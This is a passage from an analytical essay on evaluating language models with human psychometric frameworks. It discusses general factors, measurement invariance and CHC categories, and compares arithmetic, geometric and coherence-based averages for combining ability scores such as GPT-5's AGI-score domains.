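Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because it included four tests of how well models handle or predict ordinary text. Studies without such tests could not have found it. The ADeLe Team cites the example of Greg Burnham's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, which found two components but used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

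Researchers also count related models as separate subjects. Suppose a sample of 20 consists of ten near-copies of model A and ten of model B, and A is better at everything. Any two tests will correlate almost perfectly, although the sample effectively contains only two subjects. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed about 85% of them, partly by comparing their names. They obtained similar results with less strict selections, which suggests that obvious duplicates were not producing the general factor. But removing models with similar names can still leave models that descend from the same few originals under different names.

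Scale can raise a model's scores on every test, just as understanding instructions well can raise a person's. If scale adds S to a model's scores on two tests, and the tests otherwise measure unrelated abilities with a variance of 1 each, the correlation between the scores is Var(S) / (Var(S) + 1). The abilities could therefore be equally unrelated in two samples of models and the correlations still differ widely. In a sample that runs from tiny models to enormous ones, Var(S) might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among models of similar scale, it might be 0.25, which gives 0.2.

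This makes changes over time hard to interpret. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models trained to reason at length began to separate from the rest. That is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. Scores also bunch together as models approach full marks on a benchmark, which can weaken correlations without any change in how abilities are organised.

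Kearns tried to separate model size from ability, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Accounting for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so by this measure size explains some of the overlap, but well under half. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. When the analysis included size and allowed for an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

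Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size. However, an analysis that allowed for the S-shape but ignored size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Most of the change therefore came from correcting for how percentage scores flatten near 0 and 100. An ordinary factor analysis treats a gain from 50% to 60% as equal to a gain from 89% to 99%, although the second may be a larger improvement.

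### A shared ability, or computation and data

A general factor among models could have several causes. Models with more parameters are usually also trained on more data and with more computation, and developers work on many benchmarks at once. Each of these would make a model better at unrelated tasks, even if no process inside it contributed to all of them. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count explained about a quarter of the variation in their general factor, and that most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters. They had too little information to test whether the amount or quality of training data mattered.

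The general ability could be real even if it is linked to computation. Training on more text might build one general skill that helps with everything, and subtracting the effect of computation would then remove the ability the researcher wanted to measure. Researchers cannot determine whether this is the case from correlations across finished models alone.

Experiments could provide better evidence. In *Position*, a paper urging researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out that AI researchers can change a model's training and see what happens, which psychologists cannot do with a person's upbringing. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law would raise its average MMLU score considerably, but few people would say it had become more intelligent in general.

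Researchers could test a CHC category with the same kind of experiment, by training a model on some reasoning tests and checking whether its scores improve more on other reasoning tests than on tests of vocabulary or memory. A larger improvement on the other reasoning tests would be direct evidence for the assumption behind Kyllonen's argument, that highly correlated tasks share skills. If only the practised tests improved, the category would be a convenient label but of little use for predicting what a system can do.

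Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement. A student who has studied thousands of past exams can do well in many subjects without being good at unfamiliar problems. Language models are trained on far more text than any student could read, and most of the 12 tests resemble school or university exams.

### Measurement invariance and the digit span test

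Even if the same groups of abilities appeared in people and in models, their scores might not be comparable. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same construct in the same way in two populations. Sühr and colleagues explain it with the model behind factor analysis:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on a test, ξ is the ability, λ is the loading, α is the score expected of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, and ε is everything else that affects the score. Under full invariance, a person and a machine with the same ξ have the same probability of getting each possible score. Full invariance fails if λ or α differs between people and machines.

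In the digit span test, for example, an examiner reads out random digits and the person repeats them in order. Most people manage about seven. The test is useful because the limit it measures also affects other tasks, such as mental arithmetic. A language model still has the digits in its context window when it answers, so it can copy a list of fifty, much as a person could with the list on paper. Nearly every model would get full marks, whatever its other strengths, so λ among models would be close to zero.

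A longer list of digits would not fix the test. If models began to fail at several thousand digits, the cause might be a limit on the length of their answers or a tendency to lose their place in repetitive text. Both differ from the short-term memory limit that makes a person forget the eighth digit. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the size of the context window could serve as a rough measure of short-term memory, but a model may still make poor use of text that fits in its window.

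Models could still differ in something that could fairly be called working memory. In a better test, a model might read a long series of swaps between objects and report where each one ended up. Even with the text in view, it would have to keep updating the positions to find the answer. Before comparing scores on such tests with human scores, evaluators would have to show that models that do well on one of them tend to do well on the others.

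A difference in α causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a test has the same loading in people and models, but an awkward answer format lowers every model's score by 10 points. The test still ranks models correctly, but if human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a model whose ability equals the human average will appear to outperform only 16% of people. Google DeepMind's percentiles would be vulnerable to this error, as are the human pass marks in the AGI score. Giving people and models the same instructions, as Google DeepMind proposes, does not guarantee that the instructions are equally clear to both.

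### Human questionnaires given to models

Most direct checks of measurement invariance in language models concern personality. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire 100 times. On one item, respondents say whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers to this item (a loading of 0.60). In GPT-4's answers, it explained about 6% (a loading of 0.25).

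The human figure describes differences between people, while the model figure describes differences between repeated answers from one model, so the two are not fully comparable. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is debatable. Researchers could instead sample many models, but nobody has settled what a representative sample would be. A leaderboard may list thousands of models derived from a handful of originals, and new models soon replace the ones used to calibrate a test.

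Other studies report similar problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study, led by Sühr's co-author Florian Dorner, in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers were consistent enough to pass a common reliability check but did not group into the five personality factors found in people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some were negatively correlated with it.

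These are good reasons not to describe a chatbot's personality from a questionnaire, but they apply less to cognitive tests, which are scored on right answers instead of self-descriptions. Agreeing with every statement can make a model look agreeable, but it doesn't help the model solve an equation. Still, the results show that a test can be consistent without measuring in models what it measures in people, so developers of cognitive tests need to check for this too.

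### The claim that CHC theory and language models are incompatible

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, November 2025) makes the strongest claim against CHC categories, concluding that human cognitive frameworks are "fundamentally incompatible" with language models. Reddy tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing. Reddy marked the answers both by exact match with the expected answer and by having a language model judge whether they contained the right idea.

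The exact-match marks and the judge's marks had a correlation of only 0.175 over 1,800 answers. On crystallised knowledge, every model scored 100% by exact match, while the judge gave them between 25% and 62%. Reddy calls this statistically impossible under valid measurement and takes it as proof that CHC categories do not apply to machines.

A fault in the marking is a far more likely explanation. An answer that exactly matches the correct one should also satisfy a judge who looks for the right idea. In Reddy's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives a long sentence about Paris, which fails the exact match but gets full marks from the judge. If many answers were like this, exact matching would give lower scores than the judge, as it did in the other three areas, and could not give every model a perfect score.

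The paper's IQ scores also fail to reflect which of the top two models gave better answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 121.4, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 115.0, but the judge gave Claude higher marks in all four areas, and exact matching gave it higher or equal marks.

Even with sound marking, the experiment would not have tested CHC theory. Both methods marked the same answers, so a disagreement between them concerns the marking, not how abilities are organised. A person who answered in full sentences would also be marked wrong under exact matching. Reddy reports no factor analysis and no human sample, so the study cannot show whether tests that group together in people also group together in models.

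Reddy's theoretical argument does not depend on these results. People can hold only a few items in mind and gradually forget things, while a language model can process everything in its context window in parallel. Reddy compares giving models human tests to measuring a river's athleticism by its speed. The argument works well against digit span, which depends on a human limit, but much less well against a history test, because a system can know when Napoleon escaped from Elba regardless of how it stores the date.

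### Using the list without assuming a human mind

An evaluator can use a list of human abilities without claiming that machines are built like people. Testing whether a system can do the mental work of a well-educated adult requires a list of what such adults can do, and human psychology is a sensible source for it. The evaluator uses the list to choose what to test, then reports what the system did.

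In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of inferring human-like processes from human-level performance. Their example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models without that training could match people's choices about as closely on one decision task when given information about how the task worked. Matching people's choices is therefore poor evidence that a model chooses the way people do.

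Sühr and colleagues distinguish reflective measures from formative ones. In a reflective measure, an ability causes the test results, as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer. In a formative measure, the results make up the score, as prices make up a price index. The index is useful even if no hidden cause makes the prices of bread and train tickets move together. If the AGI score is formative, six points for a domain mean only that the system earned six of the available points.

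On this reading, evaluators can still use CHC categories as a checklist, either to set a target for AGI or to notice that a collection of benchmarks contains nothing on hearing. They can also still compare a system's scores with people's. If a system solves more puzzles than 80% of adults, that result holds for those puzzles however the system solves them. But saying that the system has more fluid reasoning than 80% of adults requires measurement invariance, and predicting how it will do on different puzzles requires evidence that success on the two kinds is correlated.

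### Judging the categories by prediction

The ADeLe Team argues from experience that the initial choice of categories matters little for predicting a model's successes and failures, as long as evaluators test how well the categories predict them and select the relevant ones. Zhou and colleagues' results on unfamiliar tasks are evidence that their 18 dimensions are useful for prediction.

The approach does not depend on abilities grouping the same way across models as across people, because ADeLe assesses each model separately. If every model failed at the same level of logical reasoning, there would be no reasoning factor, but the ratings would still predict which questions each model would get wrong. The lack of a separate factor is therefore no reason to drop an ability from a profile.

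If the categories predict how a system performs, that justifies using them to decide which tasks to give it and which answers a person should check. Accurate predictions do not show that the categories correspond to separate parts of the system, since a different list might predict equally well. They also do not justify comparisons with people, because ADeLe's levels do not come from a human sample. Evaluators have to test these predictions again for each new model and each category. For example, spatio-physical reasoning is well established in human psychology, but ADeLe's ratings of it have so far predicted poorly where models fail.

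## How many top-level categories to report and how to combine them

Longer and shorter lists of abilities can predict a model's results about equally well, so evaluators have to choose the length partly on other grounds. Existing frameworks report between one and eighteen numbers. The choice affects which weaknesses a reader can see, how many test questions the evaluator needs and, if the framework also gives a total, how high that total is.

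The AGI score's total and the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, are both single numbers. The time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a system completes about half the time. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* calls the time horizon easy to understand but objects that it reduces every aspect of difficulty to one proxy. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) use two categories. They wanted equations for how AI use might change human thinking over decades, and ten variables would have made the equations much harder to analyse.

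| Number | Categories | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AGI score's total; METR's time horizon | Easy to compare and follow over time |
| 2 | Fluid and crystallised intelligence (Jolakoski and colleagues) | Keeps a mathematical model manageable |
| 3 | Comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) | Factor analysis of 29 language models |
| 4 | The four axes of the August 2026 analysis | Statistical fit to the scores of people and models |
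| 5 | The AGI score's domains after merging | An illustration, worked out below |
| 8 | Prunty and colleagues' merged capabilities | The test questions could not separate more |
| 10 | The AGI score's domains | Broad abilities in CHC theory |
| 10 | Google DeepMind's faculties | Research on mental processes |
| 11 | ADeLe's broad dimensions, including unguessability | Groups of related scales |
| 14 | Hernández-Orallo and Vold's abilities | Six lists merged and kept short |
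| 18 | ADeLe's demand scales | Some broad dimensions split into specific ones |

The factor studies do not establish that a report should use three or four top-level categories, because a weakness that all models share produces no factor, however important it is to users.

### GPT-5 in five categories

Suppose an evaluator takes Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains and merges general knowledge, literacy and mathematics into one category, the three memory domains into another, and sight and hearing into a third. Reasoning and speed stay as they are, and all five categories have equal weight. GPT-5's published scores then become:

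| Merged category | Original domain scores | Merged score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and school skills | General knowledge 90%, reading and writing 100%, mathematics 100% | 97% |
| Reasoning | 70% | 70% |
| Memory | Working memory 40%, storage 0%, retrieval 40% | 27% |
| Sight and hearing | Vision 40%, hearing 60% | 50% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | **57%** | **55%** |

The total hardly changes, but the zero for storage no longer appears. GPT-5's memory score of 27% looks much like its 30% for speed, as if it were merely weak at both. A system with 20% for storage and 30% for each of the other two memory domains would also score 27%, even though it could retain some information between sessions and GPT-5 could not. A developer who saw only the merged score might improve working memory, which would raise the score without helping the system retain anything between sessions.

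The total stays close to 57% because several changes cancel out. Reasoning and speed now each count for a fifth of the total instead of a tenth, so together they contribute 20 points instead of 10. Knowledge and school skills together contribute about 19 points instead of 29, and memory contributes about 5 instead of 8. The changes cancel out less for GPT-4, whose total drops from 27% to 22%.

Other groupings would change GPT-5's total much more. Merging its five weakest domains into one category and leaving the other five separate would raise the total to 75%, while merging the five strongest instead would lower it to 39%. Neither grouping is defensible on psychological grounds, but they show how much an equally weighted total depends on how the domains are grouped. Weighting each category by the number of domains in it would keep the total at 57%, though the merged category would still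 hide the zero.

Ten category scores hide weaknesses too. GPT-5 scores 40% for retrieval because it earns four of the six points for fluency and none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations. Someone choosing a system to answer factual questions would care mainly about hallucinations.

### What each extra category costs

For a fixed number of questions, reporting more categories makes each category's score less precise. If a system gets about half of 1,000 questions right, its overall score has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the questions are divided equally among ten categories, the margin for each category is about 10 points, and with eighteen it is about 13.

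More categories also produce more false differences. Suppose two systems are equally good at everything, and an evaluator compares them in each category with a statistical test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is 23% with five categories, 40% with ten and 60% with eighteen. A reader who looks for the most striking gap in a long profile will often pick a false difference.

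Few questions require only one ability, so an evaluator also needs questions that combine demands in different ways. Eighteen scales with six levels each have 6¹⁸ possible combinations, about 102 trillion. Zhou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to cover them all, so they look at one dimension at a time and leave out questions that place a higher demand on another dimension. Even six such scales have 46,656 combinations, nearly three times the number of questions in ADeLe.

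Long lists also tend to contain overlapping categories. Zhou and colleagues call two dimensions redundant if nobody could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. Most of the correlations between their scales are low or moderate, so the scales generally pass this test. Two correlations are above 0.8, both involving conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. Even for these pairs, some questions could require a lot of one ability and none of the other, but existing benchmarks contain few of them.

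Prunty and colleagues had to shorten their list for this reason. They started with 18 capabilities and asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate how much each of almost 20,000 questions required each capability. The two models' ratings barely correlated for prospective memory (remembering to do something later) or for attention and inhibitory control, which counted as one capability, so the researchers dropped both. The demands for the other 16 tended to rise together, because hard questions usually require many abilities at once. The researchers merged the capabilities whose demands were most closely correlated, which left eight.

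Prunty and colleagues stress that the merged capabilities may be quite different in concept. The questions could not separate them, but a better set might. Language, one of the eight, remained a problem after merging. Every question required some language ability, but 97% required only level 1 or 2, so the questions provided little information about how far above level 2 a system's ability extended.

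A long list can also distort an average by counting related abilities several times. ADeLe has five scales for knowledge and one for mind modelling, so an average of all 18 ability scores would give knowledge 28% of the weight and mind modelling less than 6%. Zhou and colleagues publish profiles rather than averages, but the AGI score gives memory three times the weight of reasoning because memory has three domains and reasoning has one.

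### How many ratings a prediction needs

Zhou and colleagues tested how much accuracy they would lose with fewer categories. Their main predictor for each model uses 19 ratings of each question, covering the 18 demands and unguessability. They first reduced these to the 11 broad dimensions by taking the highest rating in each group. They then tried only the six ratings that had contributed most to the predictions: calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information.

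For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5, without saying what made it difficult. They also tried two existing classifications. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use, sorts learning goals into six levels, from knowledge to evaluation. Miller and Tang's classification has six types of use, such as summarising and finding information. The table gives the average AUROC for each method on familiar tasks, unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar benchmarks.

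| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broad dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Miller and Tang's types of use | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

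Two tables in the published supplement seem to have swapped captions, so the results for unfamiliar tasks are labelled as results for unfamiliar benchmarks, and vice versa. The 2025 preprint of the main paper gives 0.810 for all 19 ratings on unfamiliar tasks and 0.747 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The last three rows of the table above follow the preprint.

On familiar tasks, the predictor with six ratings correctly ranks about 81 out of 100 pairs of a success and a failure, compared with about 84 for the predictor with all 19. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the difference almost disappears. For OpenAI's o1, the shorter lists did better on those benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.710 for 19 ratings, 0.725 for 11 and 0.737 for six. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a predictor with many inputs may overfit, learning patterns specific to the benchmarks it was trained on.

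The result for six ratings is probably slightly inflated, because Zhou and colleagues appear to have picked the six using results from all the benchmarks, including those they later treated as unfamiliar. The most useful ratings also differed between model families. Logical reasoning ranked second for the Llama models but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's distilled models. A list shortened to suit one family could therefore work less well for another.

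Which categories an evaluator uses can matter more than how many. Miller and Tang's six types of use were much worse at predicting whether a model would answer correctly than ADeLe's best six ratings, and worse than a single difficulty rating. This makes sense, because a request for a summary can be very easy or very hard. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the difficulty rating came within 0.05 of the full set. One difficulty rating per question therefore gives an evaluator much of what they need to roughly rank questions by how likely a model is to get them right.

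A model's single average score gives every question the same predicted chance of success, so it cannot rank the questions, and its AUROC is 0.5.

### Predicting a failure and explaining it

A short list that predicts well may be of little use for diagnosing why a system fails and what might help. The second most useful rating in ADeLe was unguessability, which mostly depends on whether a question is multiple choice. Unguessability, atypicality and volume together predicted success on familiar tasks better than the difficulty rating did, although none of the three is an ability. Such a prediction can help someone decide which answers to check, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to improve.

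Merging related scales causes a similar loss. The question about the 58-year-old patient has a demand of 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences and 2 for formal sciences. In the version with 11 dimensions, it has a demand of 5 for knowledge. This is enough to predict that a model with little knowledge will fail. But if the model fails, the developer needs the separate scales to see that the more likely cause is a gap in medicine rather than mathematics.

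Mind modelling was the least predictive rating, so anyone shortening the list by predictive value alone would drop it first. But it contributed little because few of the questions require it, and it might be the most important category for a company that wants a system to answer complaints from upset customers. Zhou and colleagues make the same argument for keeping scales that correlate weakly with success, such as spatio-physical reasoning and everyday knowledge. They attribute the weak correlations to the benchmarks, which seldom test these dimensions.

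Evaluators could reasonably use different lists for different purposes. Software that sends each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly might need only six ratings. Developers and anyone responsible for a system in an unusual setting have good reason to want the remaining ratings too.

### Averages that penalise weaknesses

Anyone who combines categories into a total also has to decide how much compensation to allow. The arithmetic mean, which the AGI score uses, allows complete compensation: ten more points in mathematics make up for ten fewer in memory. Other averages allow less. Most of the common ones belong to a family called the generalised mean:

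M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n categories, and the exponent p controls how much high scores can compensate for low ones. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p decreases further, it approaches the lowest score. The table compares two invented systems with the same arithmetic mean.

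| Average | Scores of 50% and 50% | Scores of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 50% | 30% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 50% | 18% |
| Lowest score | 50% | 10% |

With p at 0 or below, a single zero brings the whole average to zero. GPT-5's geometric mean over the ten domains is therefore 0%, despite two perfect scores. If the evaluator replaces the zero for storage with a small number, the result depends heavily on which one:

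| Value used for storage | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 5% | 45% |

An evaluator cannot tell from the published scores which row to use. Many of the AGI score's points are all or nothing, so a system that remembered a little, but not enough to earn a point, would get the same zero as one that remembered nothing.

### The coherence-based measure of AGI

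Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system cannot be generally intelligent if it fails completely in an essential domain, however high its average. His proposed measure averages the generalised mean over every value of the exponent p from −1 to 1, so a system scores well only if its combined score stays high as p falls and strong domains compensate less for weak ones.

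| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The final score can be roughly checked from the five columns. The first and last values count half because they are at the ends of the range, so GPT-5's score is (29 + 50 + 16 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 24%. Fourati gives the arithmetic mean as 58%, although the ten published domain scores average 57%. The geometric mean is 16% instead of 0% because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.

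The case for a stricter average is strong when one ability depends on another. A system that stores nothing between sessions will struggle with a project that lasts for weeks, even if it has a perfect score in mathematics. Fourati compares this to engineered systems, in which the weakest component can limit overall performance. He also cites the positive correlations between human abilities as evidence that abilities depend on one another, but this argument is weaker. The correlations show that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but not whether someone who is bad at one thing can make up for it with another.

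The measure is very sensitive to changes near zero. Fourati simulates a future model that matches GPT-5 except for a storage score of 30%. Its arithmetic mean is only 3 points higher, but by the same five-point calculation its coherence-based score is about 54%, more than twice GPT-5's. Much of that gain comes from storage no longer being zero, since a storage score of just 1% would already give about 36%. Fourati infers from this sensitivity that small improvements in the weakest areas matter a great deal. They may, but a score that can rise by 12 points because a system recalls one item in a hundred is an unreliable way to track progress.

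The coherence-based score also depends far more on the number of categories than the arithmetic mean does. Merging the ten domains into five changes GPT-5's arithmetic mean by only 2 points, but it raises the coherence-based score from 24% to about 49%, because no merged category has a score of zero. A developer could therefore double the score by merging categories, without improving the system.

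Dividing the categories more finely has the opposite effect. Fourati also applies geometric means within the domains. GPT-5's reasoning score then falls from 70% to 19% because it earned nothing for adaptation, and its hearing score falls from 60% to almost nothing. He concludes that even 24% is too generous. But three of the abilities that lowered the hearing score, including rhythm and musical judgement, are worth only one point each. Even with abilities weighted by their points, a system that could not follow a beat but earned full marks for everything else in the hearing domain would score only about 25%. Such strict averages make sense only when every category is essential, and few people would consider rhythm essential.

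Fourati makes one comparison with outside evidence. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Those results are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. These matches are weak evidence because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard the questions are. An easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

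### Compensation within a single task

How much one ability can make up for another depends on the task. Someone who cannot hear a friend's voice at a noisy party can still recognise the friend's face. But as Prunty and colleagues point out, a person with excellent spatial reasoning still cannot drive a car without having learned the routines of driving.

Zhou and colleagues tested which kind of average best predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. For each of the 18 dimensions, they used the simple formula to turn the difference between ability and demand into a chance of success. They included the chance of guessing the answer as a 19th value, combined all the values with a generalised mean, and compared the result with the models' actual performance.

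| Exponent | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.738 | 21 percentage points |
| 0.25 | 0.757 | 11 percentage points |
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 0.741 | 14 percentage points |

Partial compensation, with an exponent of 0.25, gave the highest AUROC for 14 of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues explain that the arithmetic mean gives too little weight to the dimensions on which a model falls short, while the geometric mean may give too much weight to one or two of them. However, the advantage is small, and they report only three exponents. The guessing term may also have put the geometric mean at a disadvantage. An open question is almost impossible to guess, so this term is close to zero and lowers the geometric mean, however able the model is.

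When there are many categories, all of these averages understate the effect of a decisive weakness. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success on 17 dimensions and a 10% chance on the eighteenth, perhaps because it lacks the necessary medical knowledge. Leaving guessing aside, the arithmetic mean is 90%, the average with an exponent of 0.25 is 86% and the geometric mean is 84%. If the missing knowledge is indispensable, the true chance is nearer 10%. This may be one reason why the trained predictor, which can learn which demands are decisive, outperformed the formula.

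Prunty and colleagues use a different rule. They leave out any capability that a question doesn't require, and for each of the others they subtract the demand from the system's level to get a margin. They then combine the margins with a "soft minimum", which has one setting that moves the result from the plain average to the lowest margin. Suppose a system has margins of +2, +2 and −2, and nothing else affects the result. The plain average gives it a 66% chance of success, the lowest margin gives it 12%, and an intermediate setting of 1 gives it 28%. They chose the setting that best recovered the known capabilities of simulated agents.

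The ADeLe result concerns single questions and does not establish how to combine domain scores into an AGI score. As an illustration, an exponent of 0.25 turns GPT-5's ten domain scores into a total of about 39%. This penalises the zero for storage heavily without bringing the total to zero, and the evaluator doesn't have to invent a replacement value.

### Weights for a particular job

Equal weights suit a general definition better than a decision about which model to buy for a particular job. Suppose a school wants a mathematics tutor and gives mathematics 40% of the weight, and literacy and reasoning 30% each. GPT-5's weighted average is then 91%. A law firm that wants an assistant to keep track of its clients might give storage 30%, literacy, retrieval and reasoning 20% each, and speed 10%. GPT-5's weighted average is then 45%.

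The second figure is still too high, because an assistant that cannot remember clients from one session to the next cannot do the job. The firm would do better to set a minimum score for storage and rule out any system that falls below it. It can then use weights to rank the systems that remain.

Prunty and colleagues took their weights from employees. Each participant chose the five capabilities that mattered most for an activity and divided 100 points among them, as if designing a robot helper. The researchers averaged the points and used the averages as weights in a geometric mean of each system's capability levels. Because they estimate capabilities on a scale that never reaches zero, the mean cannot fall to zero as GPT-5's does. But a capability that nobody chooses gets no weight, and employees might easily overlook something they take for granted in a colleague, such as knowing that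 a box still exists when it is behind another box.

### Reporting in layers

An evaluator can report results at several levels of detail instead of choosing one. CHC theory already has three layers, ADeLe groups its scales under broad dimensions, and Google DeepMind lists narrower abilities under each faculty. A report on GPT-5 might begin with the total score of 57% and the scores for the five merged categories. It would then list working memory (40%), storage (0%) and retrieval (40%) under the memory score of 27%, with separate results for fluency and hallucination under retrieval.

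A minister could read the first layer, and a developer could read the last. The evaluator could also print the lowest component beside each heading, such as "memory 27%, lowest: storage 0%". This takes little space and would prevent the most serious misreading in the merged example. Fourati similarly recommends publishing the arithmetic mean with a stricter measure, so that readers can see whether a high average hides an uneven profile.

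An evaluator who reports results in layers still has to choose weights and boundaries for the top layer, which is the part that newspapers quote. Layering also does not make the lower layers more accurate. The most detailed results rest on the fewest questions, so they most need margins of error. An evaluator who cannot measure an ability separately should say so instead of filling in the gap. Prunty and colleagues had estimated systems' levels on eight merged capabilities, but employees had weighted the original list. To match systems to jobs, the researchers therefore gave every capability in a group the level they had estimated for the whole group. This is reasonable for the calculation, but a reader who saw 16 scores might think that the researchers had measured each capability separately.

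Grouping also puts each ability under one heading when it could belong under several. Hendrycks and colleagues count theory of mind as reasoning, while Google DeepMind counts it as social cognition. Headings with the same name can also cover different abilities. Google DeepMind's memory faculty includes knowledge of the world, but the AGI score's memory domains do not. Anyone comparing a system's memory scores across frameworks has to check the narrower abilities to see whether they measure the same thing.
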